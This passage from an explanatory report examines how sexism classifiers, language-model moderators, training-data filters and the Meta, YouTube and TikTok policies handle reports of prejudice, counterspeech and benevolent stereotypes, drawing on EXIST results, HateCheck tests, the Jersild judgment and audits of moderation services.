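The model recognised only about 74 of the 188 sexist tweets. Chiril and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples to learn from, since the training data contained only 637. They tried to create more by replacing words with similar ones, but the results were inconclusive.

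Although the model was mediocre, its labels made it much better at protecting women's reports than the perfect detector of "sexist content", which would have taken down all of them. The model's precision implies that it labelled about 139 tweets "sexist", about 65 of them wrongly. Even if all 65 were reports, a platform that removed only tweets labelled "sexist" would have taken down at most a tenth of the reports in the test.

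People who describe harassment often mention where it happened, so Chiril and colleagues replaced words such as "metro", "street" and "office" with a single tag for places. This raised the model's average F-score over the three classes from 0.588 to 0.655. But mentioning a place has nothing to do with the writer's commitment, and a model that relies on this clue may misjudge a report that mentions no place.

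The model made many errors on reports without a reporting verb or quotation marks. In one such tweet, the name of the politician Alain Destrem is followed by a colon and his remark that Ségolène Royal's dress reminded him of his cleaning woman. A human reader can tell from the colon whose remark it is. The model also had trouble with ironic condemnations of sexism.

Adding context helped a little. About 47% of the tweets contained a link, and Chiril and colleagues replaced each link with the title of the page it led to. They also replaced emojis with descriptions. Together, the two changes raised the average F-score from 0.540 to 0.567.

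### Two models in sequence

Chiril and colleagues then tried a two-stage design. A content model separated sexist content from everything else, and a reporting model searched the flagged tweets for reports. The F-score was 0.942 for reports and 0.791 for sexist tweets.

These scores are much higher than 0.666 and 0.452, but they cover different tweets. The content model found 71.9% of the sexist content in the test set, so about 239 of the 851 relevant tweets never reached the reporting model. Any reports the content model missed don't lower the reporting model's recall, which was 0.975 for the reports it received.

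A rough correction assumes that the content model found reports and other sexist tweets equally often. The two models together would then recognise about 70% of all reports (0.975 × 0.719), the same as the single model, and about 59% of sexist tweets, up from 39%. Chiril and colleagues' scores for the whole procedure are a fairer comparison than the scores for each class. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 83.1%, and the average F-score from 0.655 to 0.717.

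The order of the stages makes sense for moderation. If the content model misses a tweet that reports sexism, the tweet stays up, which is the right outcome. The drawback is that any sexist tweet the model misses also stays up.

### Scores for the writer's intention

In the 2025 EXIST competition, teams submitted 138 sets of predictions that gave each English or Spanish tweet a single label for the writer's intention: not sexist, direct, reported or judgemental.

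The best entry came from Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu (2025), who describe it in *Mario at EXIST 2025*. They adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, by training a separate set of additional weights for each level of labels. Like the French design, their system works in sequence, classifying a tweet as sexist or not before predicting its intention. During training, they penalised the system for confidently assigning an intention to a tweet it had classified as not sexist.

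The system's F-score was 0.817 for finding tweets that EXIST counts as sexist, but its average over the four intention labels was only 0.569. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the average gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Still, labelling intention seems to have been hard for everyone. The other four entries in the top five scored between 0.546 and 0.558, while labelling every tweet "not sexist" would have scored 0.160.

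Plaza and colleagues, who organised the competition, describe one team that compared a model trained on EXIST's data with two language models that received no examples. The trained model did best on most measures, and the team's three entries for intention scored 0.480, 0.266 and 0.253. The trained model probably did better because EXIST's labels are unusual. They count a tweet condemning sexism as "sexist", which a model without examples is unlikely to predict.

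### How EXIST's official metric ranks mistakes

EXIST ranks entries by a measure called ICM, the Information Contrast Measure. It gives each label an information value in bits, and rarer labels are worth more: a label that applies to half of the tweets is worth 1 bit, and one that applies to an eighth is worth 3. The score for a tweet is:

ICM = 2 × (value of the system's label) + 2 × (value of the correct label) − 3 × (value of both labels together)

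If both labels fall under "sexist", the value of "sexist" counts only once in the last term. This reduces the penalty for confusing two sexist categories.

In an invented collection, half of the tweets are not sexist, a quarter are direct, an eighth are reported and an eighth are judgemental. The label "not sexist" therefore carries 1 bit of information, "direct" 2, "reported" 3 and the parent label "sexist" 1. If a system labels a reported tweet "direct", the two labels share the parent's 1 bit, so together they carry 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 bits, and the score is 2×2 + 2×3 − 3×4 = −2. If it labels the tweet "not sexist", the labels share no parent and together carry 3 + 1 = 4 bits, so the score is 2×1 + 2×3 − 3×4 = −4.

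| Correct label | System's label | ICM | Result if the platform removes "direct" tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Reported | 3 | Report stays up |
| Reported | Direct | −2 | Platform removes a report |
| Reported | Not sexist | −4 | Report stays up |
| Direct | Reported | −2 | Sexist tweet stays up |
| Direct | Not sexist | −3 | Sexist tweet stays up |

The mistake with the lowest score in the table does no harm on this platform, so a moderation team choosing between entries should compare how many reports each one labels "direct". The competition's rankings don't include that number, and two entries with the same ICM could treat reports very differently.

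No newer round has tested intention in tweets. In *EXIST 2026*, Plaza and Carrillo-De-Albornoz (2025) announced that the 2026 competition would cover memes and TikTok videos. Memes have no "reported" label, so meme results don't show how well systems recognise testimony.

Fasulo and colleagues came fourth at classifying the intention of memes when the organisers scored systems on soft labels, but twelfth on single labels. Their best single-label result was 0.501 on a version of ICM where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for assigning no labels. In their earlier tests, two versions of the system that differed only in their random starting point had average F-scores of 0.519 and 0.489, so a gap of two or three hundredths between entries may be due to chance. The labels also limit what any system can achieve, since annotators barely agreed on the intention of these memes, as Arcos and colleagues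 note.

### Language models and counterspeech

In the experiments so far, developers trained models on labelled reports. A platform may instead ask a general language model whether a post is hateful, without mentioning reports. Gligorić and colleagues tested how this approach treats counterspeech, using pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts. They measured how often each system wrongly flagged a reply and how often it missed a hateful statement.

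| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged a slightly larger share of the counterspeech than of the hateful statements, so on this test it did slightly worse than random guessing. GPT-4 did best overall but still flagged about one counterspeech reply in eleven. All of these systems are now old, and the test was small, with a margin of error of ±5 percentage points for GPT-4's false positive rate.

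Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. In a combined set that also included replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had confused use and mention, and 4.5% of the others. This is consistent with the confusion causing the false positives but doesn't prove it, because an ambiguous reply could cause both errors.

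Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag replies wrongly. Among replies to hate speech, it flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. But that is about two replies out of seven and six out of 83, so the comparison rests on very few quotations. The pattern was clearer among replies to misinformation, where the figures were 25% and 9.8%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is severe. If so, the quoted words may be responsible rather than the punctuation.

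Among replies to misinformation, the models also made fewer mistakes when the writer used words such as "fake", "lies" or "misleading", and more when the disagreement was subtle. This suggests they would probably have trouble classifying post B, "My manager told me women can't do engineering", whose writer doesn't express disagreement. However, the study covered only counterspeech, so it is unknown how often the models would have flagged plain testimony.

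Error rates also varied between the groups that the replies defended. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies about Jews, 9.1% of those about people of colour and 4.8% of those about Muslims, but only 1.2% for women and 0.8% for migrants. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the models treat the mere mention of some identities as unacceptable. The rates could instead differ because replies about Jews repeat different hateful claims from replies about migrants. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the sentence the same and change only the group.

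### A prompt that explains the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then changed GPT-4's prompt. They explained the difference between use and mention and stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. They also added worked examples and told the model to reason step by step, deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before classifying the text.

This prompt lowered the share of counterspeech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged from 8.89% to 1.55%, but also lowered the share of hateful statements it caught from 80.0% to 77.6%. The examples alone lowered the false positive rate to 5.02%, and the explanation alone to 5.41%, with almost no loss of detection in either case.

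Whether the full prompt is worth using depends on how common hateful posts are relative to counterspeech. It keeps about 73 more of every 1,000 counterspeech replies from being flagged, but misses about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful posts. If hateful posts are three times as common as counterspeech, the platform misses about one extra hateful post for each reply it spares. A platform might accept that ratio, or even a worse one, if it thinks silencing someone who opposes hatred is worse than missing a hateful post. It could also apply the full prompt only to posts that a simpler check has already flagged, which would protect replies without using step-by-step reasoning on every post.

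The experiment also gives better evidence about the cause of the errors than the comparison of error rates does, because the researchers changed the instructions and the errors fell. However, they warn that people could exploit such a rule by disguising hateful content as counterspeech, and they did not test the prompt against such attempts.

### Quotations in a newer test

HateCheck (2021) contains 3,728 short test cases grouped by the ability they test, such as recognising a threat or a misspelt insult. Many are sentence templates with a gap for a group's name. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used it in September 2026 to test four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four did very well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) between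 95.3% and 96.6%.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 (15.6%) of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to challenge it. Wang and Song don't give this figure for the other three models, so this shows that a recent model can have the problem, but not how common the problem is.

MiniMax's explanations suggest that it recognised the quotations. In one case, the explanation was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The error therefore looks more like a strict policy on repeating such phrases than confusion between use and mention. Wang and Song asked the models only whether each text was hateful and gave no rule on quotation. An instruction like the one Gligorić and colleagues wrote might correct the error, but nobody has tried that on MiniMax.

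Having human moderators review only low-confidence decisions wouldn't help much either, because they would miss most of MiniMax's mistakes. The models gave a confidence score with each answer, and for 84% of MiniMax's mistakes across the tests, that score was at least 0.9.

HateCheck also helps with the question about identity terms, because 421 of its templates exist in identical versions for seven groups. GLM's apparent bias came partly from differences between the groups' test cases. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but eight of the 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most other differences in false positives disappeared. The differences that Gligorić and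 colleagues found may also be partly due to the content of the replies, although they tested other models on other texts.

### Hostility towards women that models treat as personal

Hy4, DeepSeek and GLM still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax had no clear gap.

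Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful, with the explanation that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but the criteria in them changed with the group.

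Chiril and colleagues ranked sexist tweets that address their target as the most serious kind. The word "you" seems to have led Hy4 to treat an attack on women as a private quarrel, so a platform that uses such a model could miss the most serious posts.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's gap for women narrowed only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its outputs gave the absence of immigrants from the list as a reason. A model may therefore apply a definition in its prompt unevenly, and any group the definition omits may lose protection.

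These sentences are short and artificial, and real posts come with more context. But the sentences show that a model can exceed 95% overall accuracy and still apply a different standard to women.

### Stereotypes that hate speech classifiers pass

Post C reads, "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack." A classifier that labels it "not hateful" is correct under most definitions of hate speech. Missing the stereotype counts as an error only if someone has defined a label for stereotypes and tested the classifier on it.

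*Social Bias Probing* (Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) compiled 11,349 stereotypes, mostly from annotators' summaries of what offensive social media posts implied, and ran a hate speech classifier on them. The classifier flagged 974, or 8.6%. The paper concludes that stereotypes and hate speech are separate phenomena that need separate treatment.

The figure is little evidence of how classifiers handle kind stereotypes, however, because the collection consists of harmful claims, such as "are all terrorists" and "stir up drama". The researchers had also removed the group names so that they could insert others later, and a classifier can hardly recognise an attack on a group that the text doesn't mention. Nobody labelled which statements were hateful, so it is unknown how many of the other 10,375 were mistakes. Still, the result illustrates that a prejudiced idea in plain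 words can easily fall below a hate speech classifier's threshold.

Newer tests come closer but still don't isolate benevolent stereotypes. *MuSeD* found that language models detect explicit sexism in Spanish videos effectively, and that visual information is crucial, but Post C is not explicit. The most relevant result for a recent model is still from the British parliamentary study, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about half of the sexist speeches, though a single sentence may be easier to judge than a long speech.

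The French experiments suggest a way to improve detection. Chiril and colleagues listed words associated with gender stereotypes, including unfavourable words such as "gossipy" and favourable ones such as "loving". They replaced these words with tags for the type of stereotype and the gender, which let the model learn from praise and insults together. The average F-score for finding sexist content rose from 0.787 to 0.807. The gain was small, and they did not report results for compliments separately, so it isn't known whether the model got better at recognising them.

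A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of favourable and unfavourable claims about the same groups, add compliments to individuals that contain no stereotype, and have models label whether each text attributes a trait to a whole group, which is a different question from whether it is hateful.

### Filters that choose training text

Classifiers also affect what language models learn. Developers train these models on large collections of web pages, and many first filter out text they consider toxic or sexual. After training, they may add a guardrail, a separate model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers.

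*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two are trained classifiers. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged.

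The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate how often the systems are wrong in general. The students also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46. In 16 cases they wanted to keep a text because it was first-person testimony, and in 14 they wanted to remove one as hate speech or discrimination. Their reasons thus show a conflict between protecting reports and removing prejudice even when no language model is involved.

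The systems also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual vocabulary matched 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 30.1% and 19.4%, respectively. Both systems flagged sentences about transgender people at higher rates than those about cisgender people.

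Stranisci and colleagues describe this as the erasure of marginalised groups. Some of the gap may come from the sentences' topics, since the sample included advertisements for sexual services, which mention women far more often than men. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, but this audit didn't, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the word "woman" itself. Whatever the cause, text about women is more likely to be removed from the collection.

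The filters also left unflagged 2,948 sentences that one guardrail, MD-Judge, put in its category for toxicity and unfair representation. Many of these could be false alarms, given how often the students disagreed with the guardrails.

A word list cannot distinguish using a slur from mentioning one. It removes a woman's account of being called a slur if she spells the word out, but keeps posts A and C, which contain no forbidden words. A developer who filters training text this way may therefore remove accounts of prejudice and leave just as many politely worded stereotypes. Nobody has yet measured whether a model trained on that text becomes worse at recognising reports of prejudice. Developers could find out by training two small models on the same pages, one with the testimony and one without.

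## How platforms and courts treat each category

A classifier's score leads to a removal only if the platform has a rule to enforce. This section compares Meta's rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads as of late November 2026, YouTube's as of July 2026, and those TikTok introduced in September 2025. TikTok planned to replace its rules on September 24, 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to them, so its current rules may differ.

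All three companies treat a writer's own statement differently from a quotation, and TikTok had a separate rule for mild stereotypes. None of them sorts posts into direct, reported and benevolent prejudice.

### Prejudice in the writer's own voice

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans "direct attacks" on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sex. It uses "direct" in yet another sense, to separate attacks on people from attacks on concepts or institutions. The main rule covers a post attacking Muslims but not one attacking Islam.

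In January 2025, Meta renamed the policy, which had been called "hate speech", and dropped or narrowed many of its bans. The change log shows what happened to several kinds of statement:

| Statement | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that males are superior to females" | Banned by name | Not listed, but Meta bans unsupported comparisons of groups' inherent intelligence |
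| Women are household objects | Banned by name | Not listed |
| "I can't stand" or "I don't like" a group | Banned by name | Not listed, but a general ban on contempt remains |
| A group "shouldn't exist" | Banned by name | Not listed, but a ban on calls for exclusion remains |
| Women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Covered by the ban on excluding groups from work | Allowed |

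Post A, "Women can't do engineering", used to fit easily under "statements of inferiority", a heading that Meta has removed. A moderator must now decide whether A is an insult about women's "intellectual capacity" or their uselessness, and could reasonably answer either way. "Women shouldn't be allowed to work as engineers" still breaks the rule on exclusion from work, but "Women shouldn't be allowed to work as police officers" does not, because the rule has an exception for policing and none for engineering.

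YouTube's *Hate speech policy* is clearer about category A. It bans claims that a protected group is inferior, including statements that its members are "less intelligent or less capable". The guidelines TikTok attached to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) also banned claims that a protected group is mentally or physically inferior.

Meta also exempts content about people who make up less than half of a protected group, so "some women" may escape a rule that "women" would break. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered this exemption in a case about a German post that linked immigrants with gang rape. Meta's internal guidance was to leave a post up if reviewers couldn't tell whether it targeted more than half of a group, and Meta left this one up. A majority of the Board disagreed and recommended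 that writers should have to show that they mean less than half, for example by adding "some". A minority thought the post didn't state or imply that most immigrants are rapists.

The majority's approach suits the way people express stereotypes. "Women can't do engineering" is a generic statement, without a word like "all" or "some" to show how many women it covers. If moderators treat every such statement as unclear, the exemption protects the most common form of prejudice. Writers could easily meet a requirement to add "some", but they would at least have to make a weaker claim.

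Even a blunt rule does not guarantee removal. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2025, a Facebook user wrote that Romani people "should not exist", and Meta left the comment up after its first review. Meta removed it only after the Board drew attention to it. By then the policy no longer explicitly mentioned such statements, and Meta relied on its ban on calls for exclusion.

### Quotation and the burden of showing intent

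All three companies make room for reports of prejudice, but the writer usually bears the risk of being misunderstood.

Before January 2025, Meta allowed people to share hateful speech to condemn or report it, but would "require people to clearly indicate their intent". The current policy omits that phrase and allows such posts "where the speaker's intention is clear". A moderator can now more easily judge intent from context the writer didn't supply, such as the message the writer was answering. But Meta may still remove a post if the intention is unclear, so the change helps only writers whose purpose others can recognise.

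Under the guidance that the Board criticised, Meta gives the benefit of the doubt to users who generalise about immigrants without making clear how many they mean. It does not do the same for users who quote a prejudiced remark without making their purpose clear. A platform that wanted to protect reports of prejudice would give users who quote such remarks at least as much latitude as users who generalise.

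YouTube may allow hate speech in a video with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, which can include condemning, refuting or satirising it, or presenting opposing views. The context must appear in the video's images or sound, and a title or description isn't enough. The Future of Free Speech (2023) traces this requirement to 2019, when YouTube also set out the exception. Google, YouTube's owner, suggests that uploaders add context with an introduction, a voiceover or on-screen text.

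Journalists have no automatic exemption. Google's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020) explains that even content from a news broadcast must have a clear documentary purpose.

Requiring context inside the video makes sense because people share clips without the original description, and viewers may never read it anyway. But the rule works better for a documentary maker than for an employee who films herself saying only "My manager told me women can't do engineering", without condemning the remark or giving an opposing view. A sensible reviewer would see that she is describing something that happened to her, but YouTube's list of contexts doesn't mention testimony. A mistake could also affect her channel, since a first violation usually brings a warning and YouTube may close a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days.

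TikTok's hate speech rules allowed criticism and satire of hateful acts, along with documentary or educational content that raises awareness. An earlier version, TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024), also listed counterspeech as an exception. The 2025 guidelines required anyone quoting a hateful organisation or individual to make clear that they did not intend to promote it. That rule was written for extremists and their slogans, so it probably wouldn't apply to someone quoting a prejudiced manager.

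TikTok's rules on the sexual and physical abuse of young people expressly allowed survivors to share their own stories, but its list of permitted content under hate speech had no equivalent for people describing prejudice they had experienced. If TikTok added one line allowing such testimony, moderators would no longer have to decide whether post B is "educational" or "criticism".

Meta also lets people add context when they appeal a removal, for example that they shared hateful content to condemn it. It introduced this feature following a 2021 recommendation by the Board. The context helps a reviewer who sees only one post, but a person who reported someone else's prejudice must still discover the removal, understand the exception and argue her case.

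### Condemnation that reviewers misread

The Board's recommendation came from a case about a meme based on a cartoon in which a character has to choose between two buttons. A Facebook user replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Meta removed the meme. The Board overturned that decision, and a majority found that the user was condemning hatred or raising awareness of it.

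Anyone who knows the cartoon can see that it mocks people who hold two incompatible positions. A reviewer or classifier that considers only the words will find genocide denial on one button and a justification of genocide on the other. Meta's current satire exception covers this case well. It allows banned elements if the writer satirises them, or attributes them to someone else to mock or criticise them.

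In another case from 2021, an Indigenous artist posted a picture of a beaded belt about the abuse of children in Canadian residential schools. Its title included the words "Kill the Indian", from a notorious slogan of the schools' supporters. Meta's automated system flagged the post, a human reviewer removed it and a second reviewer rejected the appeal. The Board overturned the removal and treated the post as counterspeech. The artist had explained the work in the accompanying text, but Meta failed to take that explanation into account.

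Some people also try to misuse exceptions. In *For Educational Purposes Only*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian organisation, accepts that platforms must let people teach about Nazism, but argues that neo-Nazis exploit YouTube's educational exception to post material that glorifies Hitler. That risk supports judging the whole video, as YouTube's policy does when it disallows a documentary that promotes hatred. It doesn't support requiring a disclaimer from everyone, since a neo-Nazi can add the words "for educational purposes" as easily as a history teacher can.

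Reports can raise a different problem when they generalise about the people who hold the prejudice. Meta's rules protect men as well as women, as the Board noted in a decision on Instagram content (available in the CYRILLA database of digital rights law). A woman who writes "Men in my office think women can't do engineering" reports a stereotype about women but also generalises about men. Her post probably won't be removed, because it mentions only the men in one office. "Men think women can't do engineering" is more likely to be removed, although most readers would take both sentences as complaints about sexism.

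### A journalist who broadcast racist remarks

The leading European judgment on reported prejudice is *Jersild v. Denmark*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1994. Jens Olaf Jersild, a Danish television journalist, interviewed three members of a racist youth group called the Greenjackets and edited several hours of recording into a few minutes, in which the young men made abusive remarks about Black people and immigrants. Danish courts convicted them for the remarks and Jersild for helping to spread them.

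The European Court held by 12 votes to 7 that Denmark had violated the freedom of expression of Jersild, who had reported the Greenjackets' remarks in a broadcast. But it said that freedom of expression did not protect the remarks of the Greenjackets themselves, who meant what they said in that broadcast.

Taking the broadcast as a whole, the majority concluded that its purpose did not appear to be spreading racist views. The presenter had introduced it as part of a public debate about racism, and Jersild had challenged some of what the young men said. Although he had not expressly told viewers that promoting racial hatred is wrong and illegal, the majority did not think he had to, given the introduction, his challenges and the limits of a short news item. Four of the dissenting judges thought that someone who selects the crudest remarks from a long interview must add a clear statement of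 disapproval.

Online platforms face the same disagreement. A rule that requires explicit condemnation is closer to the dissent, while the majority's approach lets a moderator infer the purpose from the introduction, the questions and the setting. The majority's approach is better for post B, because the words "My manager told me" already show that the writer is describing an incident.

The judgment is a limited guide to moderation. It restricts criminal punishment by a state and doesn't oblige a private company to carry a post. The majority also relied heavily on the press's role in informing the public, and a woman describing her workplace is not a journalist. But her claim to protection may be stronger in one respect, because she didn't seek out the prejudice she reports.

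*Jersild* does not address kindly meant stereotypes. Criminal laws on hate speech generally concern incitement, threats and serious insults, so platforms have to decide what to do about post C.

### Favourable stereotypes in the rules

Meta's ban on "harmful stereotypes" is much narrower than that phrase, which seems broad enough to cover favourable ones. It covers only "dehumanizing comparisons" that people have historically used to attack or exclude a group and that are often linked to violence, such as blackface and the claim that Jewish people control the media. Post C resembles neither example.

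YouTube bans stereotypes that "incite or promote hatred", including when content treats them as factual. Post C treats a stereotype as factual but doesn't promote hatred, so it would probably stay up.

Praise for a group could still break Meta's rules if it compares that group's inherent intellectual capacity with another's. Meta lists such comparisons under insults. A moderator who sees "Asian people are naturally better at maths than white people" would have to decide whether the rule covers a compliment to one group that slights another.

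TikTok came closest to a rule for benevolent stereotypes. It left up stereotypes and generalisations that "may demean or undermine the inclusion of protected groups", but showed them only to adults and kept them out of the For You feed, where it recommends videos to people who don't follow the account. The rule didn't depend on the writer's hostility, so it could cover a compliment, but it didn't mention favourable stereotypes, and moderators had to judge whether a compliment was demeaning.

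The companies have not ruled on the six invented posts, but their policies suggest these outcomes:

| Post | Meta | YouTube | TikTok, 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Women can't do engineering." | Uncertain | Remove | Remove, or limit as a demeaning stereotype |
| B: "My manager told me women can't do engineering." | Leave up if the purpose is clear | Leave up if the context is clear | Probably leave up |
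| C: "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack." | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up, perhaps with limits |
| D: "Girls are just as good at maths as boys." | Leave up | Leave up | Probably leave up without limits |
| E: "My manager says women are too kind for engineering." | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up, perhaps with limits |
| F: "'Women can't do engineering.' Just quoting, but he has a point." | Uncertain, as for A | Remove | As for A |

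Post E shows a gap in TikTok's rule. The manager's remark undermines women's inclusion in engineering, but the writer may well be complaining about it. If moderators look only for the stereotype, they will stop recommending her post.

### What happens when platforms apply the rules

Platforms automate many of these decisions. TikTok (2025) reported using automation to identify and take down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its guidelines. That figure covers every kind of violation, and TikTok said in its report to California that it reserves automatic removal for the clearest ones, such as nudity. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems in its moderation.

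In a field study of posts on a neighbourhood-based social network, published in 2024, researchers found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including what were then the latest language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism. Other users also flagged these posts disproportionately.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post being suppressed thought worse of the community and their place in it. When the researchers reworded the community guidelines, people across the political spectrum became less likely to suppress accounts of racism. This is encouraging because a platform can change its guidelines far more easily than its users' attitudes. The study concerned racism on one kind of network, where neighbours may feel personally accused, so it doesn't show that people respond the same way to accounts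 of sexism on other platforms.

A user of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, told BuzzFeed News about a similar experience after community volunteers flagged her comment. "If you call out racism or intolerance, you're going to get reported," she said. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why complaint counts are a poor measure of how prejudiced a post is.

Many smaller sites buy moderation from a large company, whose service scores each post for categories such as hate or toxicity. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. Comparing two of their four test sets shows how much harder it is to detect implied prejudice. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implicit hate and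 stereotypes.

| Service | Explicit set: wrongly flagged | Explicit set: missed | Implicit set: wrongly flagged | Implicit set: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

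Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in the implicit set than in the explicit set. OpenAI's service caught 74% of the hateful texts in the explicit set and Perspective's caught 79%, but both caught fewer than half in the implicit set. The test didn't measure benevolent stereotypes separately, but a service that misses contempt expressed in ordinary words is unlikely to flag a condescending compliment.

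The services also relied on the names of groups to judge toxicity. In one test with 200 toxic and 200 acceptable texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 as toxic, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services also flagged too much counterspeech, and recommended that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

That advice would help with some of the errors. Several services were better at ranking texts than at giving yes-or-no verdicts, which suggests that their thresholds were badly placed. But no threshold can separate A from B if a service gives them the same score. The tests are also more than two years old, and the providers have had time to update their models.

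*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the live-streaming site Twitch, found the same two failures in a more extreme form. The researchers set up their own streaming accounts and sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the site's automatic filter. AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of acceptable messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower people, contrary to Twitch's guidelines.

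These are worst cases, and other datasets gave lower rates. The worst cases suggest that AutoMod relies heavily on slurs and so has the same weakness as a word list. Live chat leaves little time for more careful checks, but a site could at least hold blocked messages for review instead of discarding them.

How a post is treated can also depend on which moderation system the platform uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often scored identical sentences very differently, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Disagreement alone doesn't show which system is wrong, and two platforms may legitimately have different rules. But a platform that changes its supplier may unintentionally change its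 policy.

### Five ways to handle a benevolent stereotype

A platform that recognises a benevolent stereotype still has to decide what to do about it. There is reasonably good evidence that such statements preserve stereotypes but little evidence that they make readers more hostile, so the drawbacks of each response are especially important.

The simplest response is to leave the post alone. Most definitions of hate speech don't cover post C, its writer means well, and the women it describes may disagree about whether it is insulting. Leaving such posts up also avoids many mistakes, since annotators have not yet shown that they can apply a "benevolent" label consistently. But people seldom challenge kind stereotypes, so a platform that waits for complaints may never learn that they are accumulating. In the case about immigrants, a majority of the Oversight Board thought it appropriate for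 Meta to consider the cumulative effect of hateful posts. The same reasoning could extend to condescending posts, although the harm from each is smaller and less certain.

Recommending such posts less often, as TikTok did, addresses accumulation most directly. Followers can still see the post, nobody loses an account, and a mistaken decision harms the writer less than a removal would. TikTok also told users when it made a post ineligible for recommendation and let them appeal. But a broad rule can hide useful speech. TikTok combined the limit on recommendations with an age restriction, so if a moderator decided that a video saying "Girls are just as good at maths as boys" was demeaning, the teenage girls it was meant to encourage could no longer watch it. A platform that wants to limit recommendations should drop the age restriction for well-meant posts. TikTok doesn't appear to have published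 any test of whether its rule reduced stereotyping.

Prompting writers before they post seems well suited to people with good intentions. Nextdoor tried this with a new form after users posted warnings about "suspicious" neighbours based on race. According to Fortune (2016), the company wanted people to reconsider without feeling shamed or accused of racism, and it drew on the work of the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt. Mobility Partnership's *Confronting racial bias online* (2017) also describes her role. By Nextdoor's own later figure, the form cut racial profiling by about 75%.

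Nextdoor then introduced a notice that appears when someone types certain phrases, such as "All Lives Matter" (Nextdoor, 2021). The writer can edit the post or publish it unchanged. A similar notice could suggest "Girls and boys are equally good at maths" to the writer of D, and experiments support that exact change. Phrases such as "smart for a girl" or "even women can" could trigger the notice, but it would miss post C, which contains no stock phrase. Nextdoor has also used a model that decides whether to show a reminder based on the whole conversation (Nextdoor, 2022). Such a model might avoid correcting someone who wrote D in reply to an insult.

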